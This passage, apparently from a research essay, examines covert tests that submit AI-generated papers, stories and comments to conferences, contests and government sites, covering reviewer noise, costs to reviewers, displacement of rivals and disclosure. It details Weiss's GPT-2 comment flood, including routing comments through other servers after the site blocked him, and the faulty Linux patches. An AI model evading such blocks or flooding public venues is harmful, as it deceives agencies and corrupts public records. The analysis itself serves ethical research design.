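The committees did only slightly better than chance. A paper that one committee accepted had about an even chance of being accepted by a second. The 2021 figure for split decisions slightly understates the disagreement, because it treats the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees split on 26.6% of the rest.

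Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if we count a hesitant acceptance as agreeing with a rejection, and a hesitant rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance. But for 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to reviewers' individual opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After they adjusted for harshness and generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from these particular opinions.

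The top honours were much less repeatable than ordinary acceptances. In 2021 one committee in each pair picked 29 papers in total for talks or special mention and the other picked 25. They agreed on only three, which is 8% better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing which papers to highlight may be more subjective because it also involves guessing what will interest a broad audience. A literary jury makes a similar judgement when it picks one winner from a strong shortlist, so a prize may be weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

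The experiment also shows how much a second submission can raise the chance of acceptance. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the copied papers on average, but 34.2% of the papers were accepted by at least one committee. A company that sends each paper to two equally strict conferences and reports only the better result could therefore raise its success rate by half without improving any paper. The rate would have risen to 40% if the two committees' decisions had been unrelated, but they partly agreed.

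Acceptances at a less selective venue are more repeatable, partly because a paper accepted once is more likely to be accepted again by chance. If two panels each accepted 70% of papers at random, a paper accepted by one would still have a 70% chance of being accepted by the other. So repeatability at such a venue doesn't show that the judges can tell good papers from bad.

These experiments were also secret tests of reviewers. In 2021 the organisers did not tell the committees handling copied papers about the experiment, because they feared that knowing would change how the committees behaved. Unlike Boghossian, the organisers had an ethics board's approval, and they had announced randomised experiments on the review process in the call for papers. They told the authors about the experiment before the first reviews came out and accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless it had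 a fatal flaw.

Other venues may be able to estimate their own noise without reviewing papers twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation reproduced the disagreement that NeurIPS observed in 2021. A tester could use such an estimate to work out beforehand how many entries would be enough.

### Accepted papers can be wrong or copied

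Two committees can agree about a paper and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting references. These committees would always agree, but their agreement wouldn't show that the papers were good.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how often the 2014 papers were later cited. Among the 414 accepted papers they analysed, review scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a crude measure of influence, and accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Even so, differences in score among accepted papers seem to mean little.

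Citations don't measure whether a result is correct. Reviewers usually judge what authors write and rarely repeat their experiments. The AI Scientist's successful paper had overlapping training and test data, which the team found only when it checked the code. Lu and colleagues list other common faults in the system's papers, including inaccurate citations, duplicated figures and code that doesn't carry out the main idea. Reviewers may catch some of these, but Bohannon's test shows that an editor may accept the paper anyway.

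Reviewers are no more reliable at judging originality. In a 1982 study, Peters and Ceci used invented names to resubmit articles to the journals that had printed them less than three years earlier, and 35 of 38 editors and reviewers didn't notice. Search tools have since made word-for-word copying much easier to find. A borrowed idea in new words is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the earlier work. An AI system trained on a large body of research could reuse ideas this way without its developers noticing, so they need to search for earlier versions of an idea themselves before calling it new.

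Reviewers also disagree about what needs an ethical check. At NeurIPS in 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the copied papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they both flagged only three of the same papers. Other reviewers might therefore have flagged a paper that passed without an ethics review.

In other venues, judges may not be trying to decide whether work is correct. A forum user who changes their mind has found an argument convincing, which is why the Zurich bots could succeed with invented life stories. A prize jury doesn't check whether a story borrows its plot. To make a claim about truth or originality, a tester needs experts to check the AI work separately. The experts should check human entries the same way, since those contain mistakes too.

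### What a sound test needs

A venue's ordinary submissions are a convenient human baseline, but they may differ from the AI work in topic, length and ambition. For a closer match, workshop organisers could list research questions and have both the AI system and human volunteers write papers on them, in the same format and with the same length limit. The choice of volunteers depends on the claim being tested. A company that says its system works at the level of a doctoral student needs papers by doctoral students. If reviewers can ask for changes, both groups need the same chance to respond. To show that judges can't recognise bad work, the tester also needs entries with planted errors, some by people and some by AI.

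**The number of entries has to be fixed in advance.** A company that keeps entering contests until it succeeds will almost always have a success to announce. With a 5% chance each time, it needs 20 entries on average. The number also has to be large enough. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the human papers and 50% of the AI papers. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of significance, the tester needs about 93 papers of each kind. That is about 186 in total, more than four times as many as the ICBINB workshop received. If the tester compares the reviewers' scores instead of their decisions, just under 60 of each are enough, because a score shows whether a paper barely passed or passed easily. Smaller workshops could pool their results if each one has both kinds of paper.

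The simplest written rule for selecting outputs is to submit the first complete one for each question. A company that wants to test its model together with its staff can let them choose the best of 20 outputs, but it has to record how many there were, who chose and what they looked for. Sources on the AI Scientist test differ on what the selectors looked for, and a dated protocol would have settled that. Human authors should have the same freedom to discard drafts. The company could also submit a randomly chosen output alongside the staff's favourite, and the difference between their scores would show how much the staff contributed.

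The tester should publish the scores of all entries, including those that failed, and should count papers that the venue never decided on. Unlike many companies that announce a single acceptance, Bohannon accounted for everything he sent out. He reported 157 acceptances, 98 rejections, 20 journals that were still reviewing the paper, and 29 whose owners seemed to have abandoned them.

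## What the test costs reviewers and rival entrants

A sufficiently large test would include 93 AI papers. At six hours per paper, reviewing them would take 558 hours, mostly from people who get nothing for it. A more precise test needs more papers, so it takes more of their time. Rival entrants and buyers can also be harmed by a test they did not choose.

### The cost of judging one paper

Estimates of reviewing time rely on what reviewers report. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a 2021 survey of 354 people, the median was four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) compared earlier surveys and settled on six hours per review. They valued an American reviewer's time at $69.25 an hour, and assumed three reviews for each accepted paper and two for each paper rejected after review.

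*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses a working figure of two hours per review for machine learning conferences, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), by the same researchers, uses three. Both figures are consistent with a *Nature* survey, cited in All Global News' *AI Startups Accused of Misusing Peer Review*, in which 40% of academics spent two to four hours on a review.

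| Case | Reviews | Hours per review | Total hours | Cost at $69.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, lower estimate | 3 | 2 | 6 | $416 |
| Conference, higher estimate | 3 | 3 | 9 | $623 |
| Journal rejects the paper after review | 2 | 6 | 12 | $831 |
| Journal accepts the paper | 3 | 6 | 18 | $1,247 |
| Average journal submission | 1.4 | 6 | 8.4 | $582 |

The last row allows for papers that editors reject without review. Aczel and colleagues assume that of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 this way and 25 after review, and accept 30. The journal figures may be too high, because they include six hours even for rereading a revised paper. With the medians from *Scientific sinkhole*, an accepted paper takes ten hours instead of 18.

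On the conference figures, Sakana's three workshop papers took 18 to 27 hours to review, worth about $1,250 to $1,870, if each had three reviews. That is little for an experiment that *Nature* published, but the work falls on people who may already have plenty of reviewing to do. ICLR gave its 2026 reviewers five papers each and two weeks to review them, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), so one more paper would have increased a reviewer's workload by a fifth. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates that its respondents average 25 to 32 reviews a year.

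Reviewers in one large submission system accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to data cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). At those rates, an editor looking for two reviewers would have needed to send about five invitations in 2018 and nine in 2024. In Achim's economic model, reviewers offer time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. A paper that the tester has already promised to withdraw will contribute nothing to the literature. Reviewing it may still contribute to the experiment, but only reviewers who know about the experiment can consider that when deciding how much time to offer.

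### How small tests add up

Sakana's three papers were 7% of the workshop's 43 submissions. If twenty laboratories had each sent only three, the workshop would have had 60 AI papers and 40 human ones. Without more reviewers, someone with two papers to read would instead have had five.

Test submissions make up a smaller share of the total at a larger venue, but they take reviewers just as long. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026. Three more would have been about 0.01% of the total and taken reviewers 18 hours. If twenty laboratories had each submitted three, reviewers would have spent 360 hours on them, or nine full working weeks.

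If the number of reviewers doesn't keep up with submissions, other authors are harmed too. ICLR reviewed 18,791 papers in 2026 and 40,458 in 2027, while reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated having fewer reviews and found that it lowered the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Giving the 2027 papers as many reviews each as in 2026 would have taken about fifty more working years. So an AI paper can hurt a human rival without beating it, by taking a review that the rival's paper would otherwise have had. The effect would be visible with thousands of AI papers, but not with three.

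### Cheap to produce, expensive to judge

*Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that produces a bioinformatics manuscript for about $0.31. *AppliedScientist* (2026) puts the cost of revising a paper, including new experiments and five rounds of automated feedback, at about $65. By the lower estimate, judging a conference paper costs about 1,300 times as much as producing that manuscript and six times as much as that revision.

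A careful tester may spend more than the venue does. Twenty drafts at $65 each cost $1,300, and staff still have to read them to choose the best. The venue's share of the burden is greatest when the tester submits whatever the system produces.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to be a rough filter. AI has made writing much easier without making checking easier to the same degree. Every reader who wants to check a paper has to work out how its evidence supports its claims, so the community repeats the same work many times. Ma doubts that better models alone will solve this, since a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, and someone still has to check each of them.

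Automated screening could relieve reviewers of some of this work, but probably not the hardest part. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, distinguish flawed papers from sound papers that don't matter much. The second kind passes a check for errors, so a person still has to judge importance. Finding errors is also difficult. In a trial they cite, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions.

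Better AI entries can take up more of a venue's time than bad ones, because an editor can dismiss a hopeless paper quickly, while a competent one goes to reviewers and takes hours. Lawford (2026) reports in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, and editors were much more likely to reject these without review.

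Submission limits shift some of the burden back to the tester. From 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit each author to three submissions a year. A scholar who submits an AI paper there under their own name as a test will have only two left that year for their own work.

### When an AI entry displaces a person

An AI entry that takes one of a fixed number of prizes displaces someone. If the invented Ruth Ganley takes one of twelve places on a shortlist, the thirteenth story doesn't reach the three novelists. Withdrawing Ganley's story later helps the thirteenth writer only if the foundation promotes that writer's story in time for the novelists to read it. In a contest with several levels of prize, an AI entry can displace more than one writer. If the Jiangsu contest had a fixed number of prizes at each level, the AI story that won second prize moved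 one writer down to a lower prize and left another without one.

Conferences are more complicated because some limit the number of papers they accept, while others accept a roughly constant share. Let *p* be the chance that a venue accepts the AI entry, and *a* the share of all entries it accepts. The expected number of places that human entrants lose is

- *p* if the number of places is fixed,
- *p* − *a* if the share is fixed,
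- 0 if the venue accepts everything above a set standard.

If a workshop accepts 70% of submissions however many arrive, three AI papers create about two extra places. If only one of them gets in, human authors gain about one place. Weak AI entries can therefore help human authors, although strong ones still take places from them. But a workshop with room for only 30 posters can't add places this way.

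At a large conference, nobody can tell whose paper was rejected to make room for an AI paper. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, 21% of the papers, about 8,500, had an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and acceptance among them was random. An AI paper that got in would displace one of them, but that paper's author would never find out why it was rejected, and the tester would be unable to identify the author to apologise.

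A journal without a limit on papers can publish the AI paper and every human paper it would otherwise have published, though the human papers may appear later. An AI entry in an exam marked to a fixed standard doesn't displace anyone either, unless the examiners adjust grades to fit a curve. On r/ChangeMyView, posters can award as many deltas as they like, but they have limited time to read replies.

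**In a market, an AI-written work usually takes only some of its sales from rivals.** Suppose a tester sells 200 copies of an AI-written gardening guide at $10. If half the buyers would otherwise have bought a similarly priced guide by a person, human authors lose $1,000 in sales. The other half would have bought no guide, so rivals lose nothing from those sales. But a bestseller list has a fixed number of places, so if the AI-written guide makes the list, a rival loses a place. Taking the guide off sale later doesn't give rivals back their lost sales or their place on the list.

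### Buyers who would not have bought

Some of the tester's customers would not have bought if they had known the caller was a chatbot. In Luo and colleagues' sales experiment, disclosing the chatbot beforehand cut purchases by almost 80%. Assuming disclosure persuaded nobody to buy, about four in five of the undisclosed chatbot's sales went to people who would not have bought if told. They may not all have objected to buying from a machine, since disclosure also shortened the calls.

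Suppose someone pays $10 for the gardening guide but would have paid only $4 for an AI-written one. That buyer is $6 worse off by their own estimate, even if the advice is sound. Another buyer may not care who wrote it and lose nothing. The tester can't tell these buyers apart, but can explain the test to all of them and offer a full refund. The share who accept would be a rough measure of how many mind, though some people will take the refund even if they don't mind.

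A refund doesn't make up for the hours someone spent following bad advice, or help a client who hired a freelancer and promised their own customers human work. Testers should have an expert check anything that buyers will rely on, and shouldn't keep any profit.

### Paying reviewers and rivals back

Butler and Desposato want audit researchers to donate time or money to the communities their studies affect, commit to the donation in a preregistration, and give evidence of it when they publish. They expect this requirement to lead researchers to avoid needlessly large studies and run only valuable ones.

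The simplest way to compensate reviewers is with time. Many conferences already require one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer, although about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without one. A company that enters three AI papers could have its staff write nine reviews for the same venue, without using AI. This would replace the hours reviewers lost, though not always their expertise.

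Paying money is harder to get right. The 2026 joint conference of IJCAI and ECAI, two long-running AI meetings, introduced a $100 fee for each paper with an author who appeared on another submission. IJCAI-ECAI promises all the proceeds to reviewers (*Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025), and IJCAI pays them out as discounts on conference registration. But $100 covers less than an hour and a half of an American academic's time, or about a quarter of the lower estimate for judging one paper. Aczel and colleagues also point out that universities probably pay for much of reviewers' time through salaries, so it isn't obvious who should receive the money.

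The loss to rival entrants depends on whether the tester calculates it before or after the result. Suppose the Ganley contest has a single prize of $10,000 and all 900 stories have an equal chance. The AI entry reduces each rival's chance from 1 in 899 to 1 in 900, which costs each about one cent, or about $11 in total. But if the AI story wins, one writer loses $10,000, and a donation of $11 would insult that writer.

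A better arrangement is for the tester to promise beforehand to fund a second prize equal to any the AI story wins, and a thirteenth place on the shortlist if it takes one of the twelve. The promise costs little if the model is poor, and a tester who expects the model to win can budget for it. But the organiser has to add the places before the judges finish, so a tester who keeps the test secret from the organiser can't offer this. Paying the displaced writer a year later would not replace the publicity they missed.

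Compensation also deters some testers much more than others. A doctoral student might think hard before spending $1,870, but that sum would barely affect an AI company. And paying reviewers afterwards doesn't mean they consented, since some would have refused to take part.

Testers can avoid this problem by asking for volunteers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, recruited reviewers for papers by their automated research system and got 282 reviews of 140 papers. At two hours each, that is 564 hours, so the work was no lighter than at a conference. But the reviewers had offered it, and the paper credits them by name on its first page, apart from two who are anonymous. (Two of the named reviewers also helped to build the system, which makes the panel less independent.)

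### "One more entry makes no difference"

A tester can reply that reviewers read AI papers anyway. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 19,490 submissions to ICLR 2026 and classed 1% as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI-generated, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. If the detector was right, the conference received about 195 fully AI-generated papers, and three test papers would have raised that number by 1.5%. The tester can also argue that people would at least have learned something from those three.

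That last point has some force. But the other 195 papers don't make three more any quicker to review, and ICLR already required authors to disclose AI use, so papers that concealed it are a poor standard for a tester. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) describes reviewers' attention as a commons, a limited shared resource where the harm each user does by depleting it falls mostly on others. Each of the twenty laboratories could correctly say that its own share is tiny, and together their papers would still outnumber the human ones.

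The reply works only if something limits the number of testers. An organiser who knows about the tests can accept three AI papers a year, choose among the laboratories by lot and require the winner to share the results with the rest. The other nineteen would learn much of what they wanted to know without using any more of the reviewers' time. A fully covert tester can't know that its entry is just one more, because it doesn't know how many other testers have entered the same venue that year.

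## What the test leaves behind in the venue

Reviewing an AI entry takes a few hours, but the entry can stay in the venue for years. If the Ruth Ganley story wins and the foundation prints it in an anthology, shops will sell the anthology and critics may cite the story. Someone may later train a model on the prize's winners as examples of human writing. SCIgen's nonsense papers similarly lingered in the computing literature.

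The AI Scientist team avoided this by withdrawing its papers before publication. That is harder at a venue that immediately publishes whatever it receives, such as a government website for public comments.

### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In October 2019 a 21-year-old Harvard student, Max Weiss, secretly tested such a website. Idaho wanted to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), was inviting comments online. Weiss explains the test in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*:

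1. He downloaded 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states, changed the place names to Idaho ones, and used the result to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.
2. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and picked 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.
3. He added one of ten three-character tags to the end of each comment, so that the agency could recognise them later.
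4. A program submitted the comments over four days. After 897, the site stopped responding to Weiss's computer, and the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.
5. He regularly downloaded the site's list of comments and noted the number it had given each of his.
6. On the first business day after the consultation closed, he told CMS about the test and withdrew all 1,001 comments. He sent the agency their numbers, times and tags, along with a list of everyone else's comments.

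The bot had written 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the site. CMS agreed to disregard them.

CMS needed Weiss's lists to clean up the record, because nobody could have done it by reading the comments. Weiss showed a sample of them to 108 people who had first proved that they could spot obvious bots. They recognised 31% of the bot's comments and mistook a third of the others for a bot's. If CMS had deleted everything that readers like these suspected, it would have removed about 311 of the bot's comments and 270 of the public's, and the bot's share would have risen from 55% to 56%.

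A Southern California air quality agency had no such list when it received a batch of suspicious emails. According to Planning Magazine, it asked roughly 175 of the senders whether they had written to it. Five replied, and three of them said they had not.

Weiss could not undo everything. His comments were public for up to nine days, and some told invented life stories, including one about a social worker with more than 35 years' experience. Anyone who downloaded the comments during that time, as Weiss had done with other states' comments, got a dataset that was more than half fake. They could use the tags to identify the fake comments only if they had heard about the test.

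Weiss also kept going after the site blocked his computer. He couldn't tell whether CMS or a contractor had set up the block, but either way it was the closest equivalent to a refusal on an automated site. Wisconsin Watch (2023) quotes Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who advised Weiss on running the test ethically, as saying that the ease of such impersonation was "really important to know", but the first 897 comments had already shown how easy it was.

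### Faulty patches for the Linux kernel

Software is the hardest case, because people run what the venue accepts. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system used in phones, servers and many other devices. Programmers send in changes, called patches, and maintainers decide which ones to include.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would notice flaws introduced by patches that looked helpful. People wrote the patches, not AI, but the method was otherwise the same as in a covert entry test. The researchers sent five patches from two accounts under false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately faulty code reached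 the main version of the kernel.

The clean-up was much larger than the test. When more questionable patches arrived from the university in April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned its submissions. Nobody could be sure the university's earlier work was sound. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* puts that work at nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. Developers began removing the university's patches from the kernel. The Linux Foundation's advisory board then reviewed all the researchers' known earlier contributions, and developers kept most of the university's patches.

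The foundation also asked the researchers to account fully for the faulty patches and withdraw their paper. In their apology, reproduced in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, the researchers admitted wasting the community's reviewing effort "without its knowledge or permission". Their department later called the project "inappropriately designed" in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), and pointed out that the board had missed an account from which a visiting student had sent four patches. The researchers could have spared the maintainers much of this work by giving them a complete list in 2020, as Weiss did for CMS.

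An AI system's patch could be harder to deal with than the Minnesota researchers' patches, because they knew which flaws they had written, while someone who submits an AI system's patch may not know whether it has any. If manufacturers copy the patch into their products, removing it from the main version won't remove it from those products.

A promise to withdraw everything can also do harm, because if the AI patch fixes a real security hole, removing it reopens the hole. It is safer to arrange beforehand for one senior maintainer to hold the patch back once the reviewers have approved it. The researchers still get their result, and the maintainer can decide whether to use the patch knowing where it came from. The advisory board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to best practice for researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

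### Withdrawn prizes and disputed authors

A covert test can also make people in a venue suspicious of one another, as it did on r/ChangeMyView. But suspicion was already common in 2026 because of contest entries unrelated to research.

The clearest case is a photography contest in Hohhot, in northern China. The winning picture showed three sanitation workers laughing on a bench, and viewers noticed garbled writing on their vests. The organiser confirmed in July that AI had generated the picture, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). The organiser revoked the prize and removed the picture from the official record. It also suspended the whole contest, which ran every two months, so photographers who had never used AI could no longer enter it.

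An AI-altered picture of a ram won first place in the "Neon Lights" category at the Maryland State Fair. In *An open letter to the Board of Directors*, Baltimore photographer Wriston (2026) complained that the picture broke the contest's rules and discouraged the people who had followed them. Wriston had a point about the other entrants, but the rules were less clear than the letter suggests. Bensimon (2026) reports in *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* that the category allowed "embellished" pictures. The fair responded to the complaints with new rules on generative AI.

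The other two disputes concern writers who deny the accusations. In October *The Atlantic* reported that an AI detector had flagged "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize. Kundizeza said the story was his own work, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). The prize's trustees investigated for a month. They interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. On 11 November the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood, according to The Caine Prize's *Press* page.

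Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won a prize from the French retailer Fnac before an anonymous account on X accused him of using AI to write nearly all of it. Detectors disagreed about the book, and both his publishers initially supported him, according to 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026). Two days later the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list of 16 candidates for France's best-known literary prize, saying it was in all likelihood very largely AI work, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026).

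Fabris (2026) reports in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* that Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, broke with him on 21 October because of traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's files. Boréal still did not know how much AI he had used, according to Yu, and Orélien had denied that a machine wrote any sentence. So the publisher's evidence points to some use of AI, but doesn't establish the Académie's much stronger claim.

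Losing a place on a prize list doesn't take a book out of circulation either. By the end of September, shops had sold nearly 65,000 copies of the novel in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026).

In both literary cases, the most useful evidence came from the writer's files. This is awkward for a covert tester, because Ruth Ganley has no drafts. If the foundation investigates, the tester must confess or forge drafts. The tester should confess, even if that ruins the measurement.

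### What a detector's score is worth

A detector's score can't settle who wrote a story. Like suspicious judges, detectors flag mostly human work when AI entries are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. In a contest with 900 entries, two of them AI-made, it will flag about two AI stories and nine human ones. More than four out of five accusations will be false. If 23% of the entries are AI-made, about 97% of the accusations will be correct. (Real error rates also vary with the kind of writing.)

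Confident human accusers make mistakes too. When a picture of an owl under a red and purple sky won a National Wildlife Federation contest, many photographers accused the winner, Kellie Carter, of using AI. One of them, Liz Tran, thought red auroras over Oklahoma in June 2025 were implausible. But a strong geomagnetic storm at the time could have caused them, as both Tran and the federation told PetaPixel (*AI or a Composite?*, 2026). That doesn't prove how Carter made the picture, but it removes one of the main reasons for the accusation.

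An organiser's response can also hurt people nobody has accused. In 2024 the organisers of a poetry competition for migrant workers in Singapore announced eight winners, then decided, partly on the basis of AI detectors, that AI had generated three of the poems. According to Yu, they recalled the entire list, so the other five poets lost their wins too.

### Whether an announced test helps organisers

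Someone who announces a covert test can argue that it warns organisers about a weakness before a cheat exploits it. Weiss's test is the best example. Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) says he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies. CMS says it added safeguards in response.

Agencies already knew about cruder bots, which in 2017 had sent millions of comments on internet regulation, made largely by swapping synonyms in standard sentences. Researchers could find those comments afterwards by looking for the repeated patterns. In 2019 Weiss added new and useful information by showing that this method would no longer work, because his bot's comments were all different.

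A prize organiser in 2026 would learn much less from the news that an AI story had reached a shortlist. Contests have been changing their rules without help from testers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reports that the Colorado State Fair began requiring artists to disclose AI use a year after an AI image made with Midjourney won there in 2022. The Caine Prize found no evidence against its winner but still introduced AI declarations, guidance for judges and a published process for handling future concerns.

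Tests can count the AI entries that nobody noticed, which scandals can't. The Hohhot organiser knows that a viewer once spotted garbled lettering produced by AI, but it can't know how many better AI pictures got through. If a tester enters ten AI pictures and the judges catch three, the organiser learns that the judges missed seven.

Nobody seems to have measured how much an announced test adds to suspicion in a contest. The effect is probably small where people already suspect each other, and larger in a venue that has had no scandal. It also depends on how much the announcement reveals. If the tester says only that AI wrote one of the twelve stories on a shortlist, eleven human writers will have to answer questions about their work.

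Organisers' precautions also make later covert tests harder to defend. In *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* (Li, 2026), Bu Xiting of the China Cultural Industry Association recommends that contests require entrants to declare that their work is authentic. He thinks organisers can't realistically expect to detect every AI entry. Under such a rule, a covert tester has to sign a false statement, which is worse than leaving something unsaid. The precautions also make earlier results out of date. Weiss's 55%, for example, describes the CMS website before it added safeguards.

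### When the human entries are partly AI

Undisclosed AI work also damages the comparison that a test relies on. Weiss treated the other 809 comments as human, but his own test showed that the site couldn't keep bots out. Some of the "human" comments that his readers judged to be a bot's could have been written by bots. A few still contained "Insert Comment Here", presumably from a campaign group's template.

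The problem is larger in contests that accept AI entries. The Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for short fiction, received 2,107 entries for its 2026 edition, and the organisers counted 491 of them (23%) as partly AI-made, according to Yu. A tester who compared an AI story with the average entry would be comparing it with a mix of human and partly AI-made work.

Let *H* be the average score of people working alone, *M* the average score of people working with AI, and *A* the average score of stories by AI alone. If a share *q* of the baseline entries had help from AI, the gap that the tester observes is

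*A* − [(1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *M*].

Suppose *H* is 60, *A* is 62 and *q* is 23%. The AI's true lead over people working alone is 2 points. If people with AI help average 68, the observed lead shrinks to about 0.2 points, and the tester will probably report a tie. If they average only 50 because many of them submit careless work, the observed lead grows to 4.3 points. The tester can't correct the result without knowing how many entrants used AI and how well those entrants did.

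AI users may have done well in the Hoshi contest. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If that division had the same share of AI-assisted entries as the whole contest, and AI made no difference to the chance of winning, there would be only about a 4% chance of three or more AI-assisted winners. But stronger writers may have been more willing to use AI, or to admit it.

"Partly AI-made" also covers very different stories. One winner apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Another had ChatGPT produce the initial material, then corrected its logic, changed the ending and added scientific details. Leaving out all 491 entries would discard some stories that people essentially wrote, but keeping them all would include a lot of machine prose. Reporting the comparison with and without these entries would at least show whether the choice changes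 the result.

The Hoshi organisers could count these entries because the contest allows AI, so writers have less reason to hide it. A contest that bans AI may have fewer such entries, but its organisers and any tester will know much less about how many there are. Stories from before ChatGPT would be a cleaner baseline if judges don't recognise them and their subjects don't seem dated. Otherwise, the tester needs volunteers who write under supervision.

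### When judges use AI

A test of human judgement also requires people to do the judging. Pangram Labs, the detection company that scanned the ICLR 2026 submissions, estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the conference's reviews. An estimate for thousands of reviews is more reliable than a verdict on a single review. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human reviews, the true share would still be about 20%.

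If AI reviews were spread at random, 61% of papers with four reviews and 51% of papers with three would have had at least one AI review. An acceptance at such a conference may therefore partly reflect one language model's review of another's output.

This can hide a real difference. Suppose human reviewers rate AI papers half a point below human papers, while AI reviewers rate them a full point above. With 21% of the reviews by AI, the average gap is

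0.79 × (−0.5) + 0.21 × 1 ≈ −0.19.

More than 60% of the human reviewers' preference has disappeared. AI reviewers may also prefer human papers, which would exaggerate the gap or leave it about the same. Readers can't tell from the average alone which has happened.

In response to AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR used detectors only to select cases for closer inspection, because detectors can produce false alarms. It said it would reject a paper for undisclosed AI use only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. That protects authors from false accusations, but a well-written AI review with no obvious errors can still pass as human.

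A tester who has the organiser's permission can reduce the problem by asking reviewers confidentially, after they submit their scores, whether they used AI and for what. Some will lie, especially if the rules forbid using AI. For a small prize, the organiser can have the judges read the shortlist on paper in a room without computers. A covert tester can't arrange either, so can't be sure that people judged the work.

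## What testers should disclose, to whom and when

A tester who keeps a secret from the judges still has to tell other people about the test, and it matters a lot when. An organiser who learns about an AI entry before announcing the results can give the prize to someone else. An organiser who learns about it from the newspapers can do little more than apologise. If the organiser has agreed to the test, a workable timetable is:

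| When | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before entering | A registry or ethics board | The full plan, under seal |
| Before entering | The organiser, or an official with no vote | The number of AI entries and the withdrawal date |
| Before judging | The judges | That some entries are AI-made, and how to opt out |
| Once the judges' decisions are on record | The organiser and the judges | Which entries were AI-made |
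| Before anyone announces a winner, pays a prize or prints a paper | Rivals whose places the AI work took | Their corrected result |
| On a date fixed in the plan | The public | All the results, including failures |

A fully covert tester tells neither the organiser nor the judges beforehand, so has to tell both within days of the decision.

### A plan that the tester can't quietly drop

Lodging a plan with a third party guards against selective reporting only if the third party eventually makes the plan public. If a tester instead publishes a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file, anyone can later check that the released plan is the original, because changing one word would change the string. But the tester could publish fingerprints of ten plans for ten contests and release only the plan that worked. A registry that publishes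 every sealed plan on a set date prevents this.

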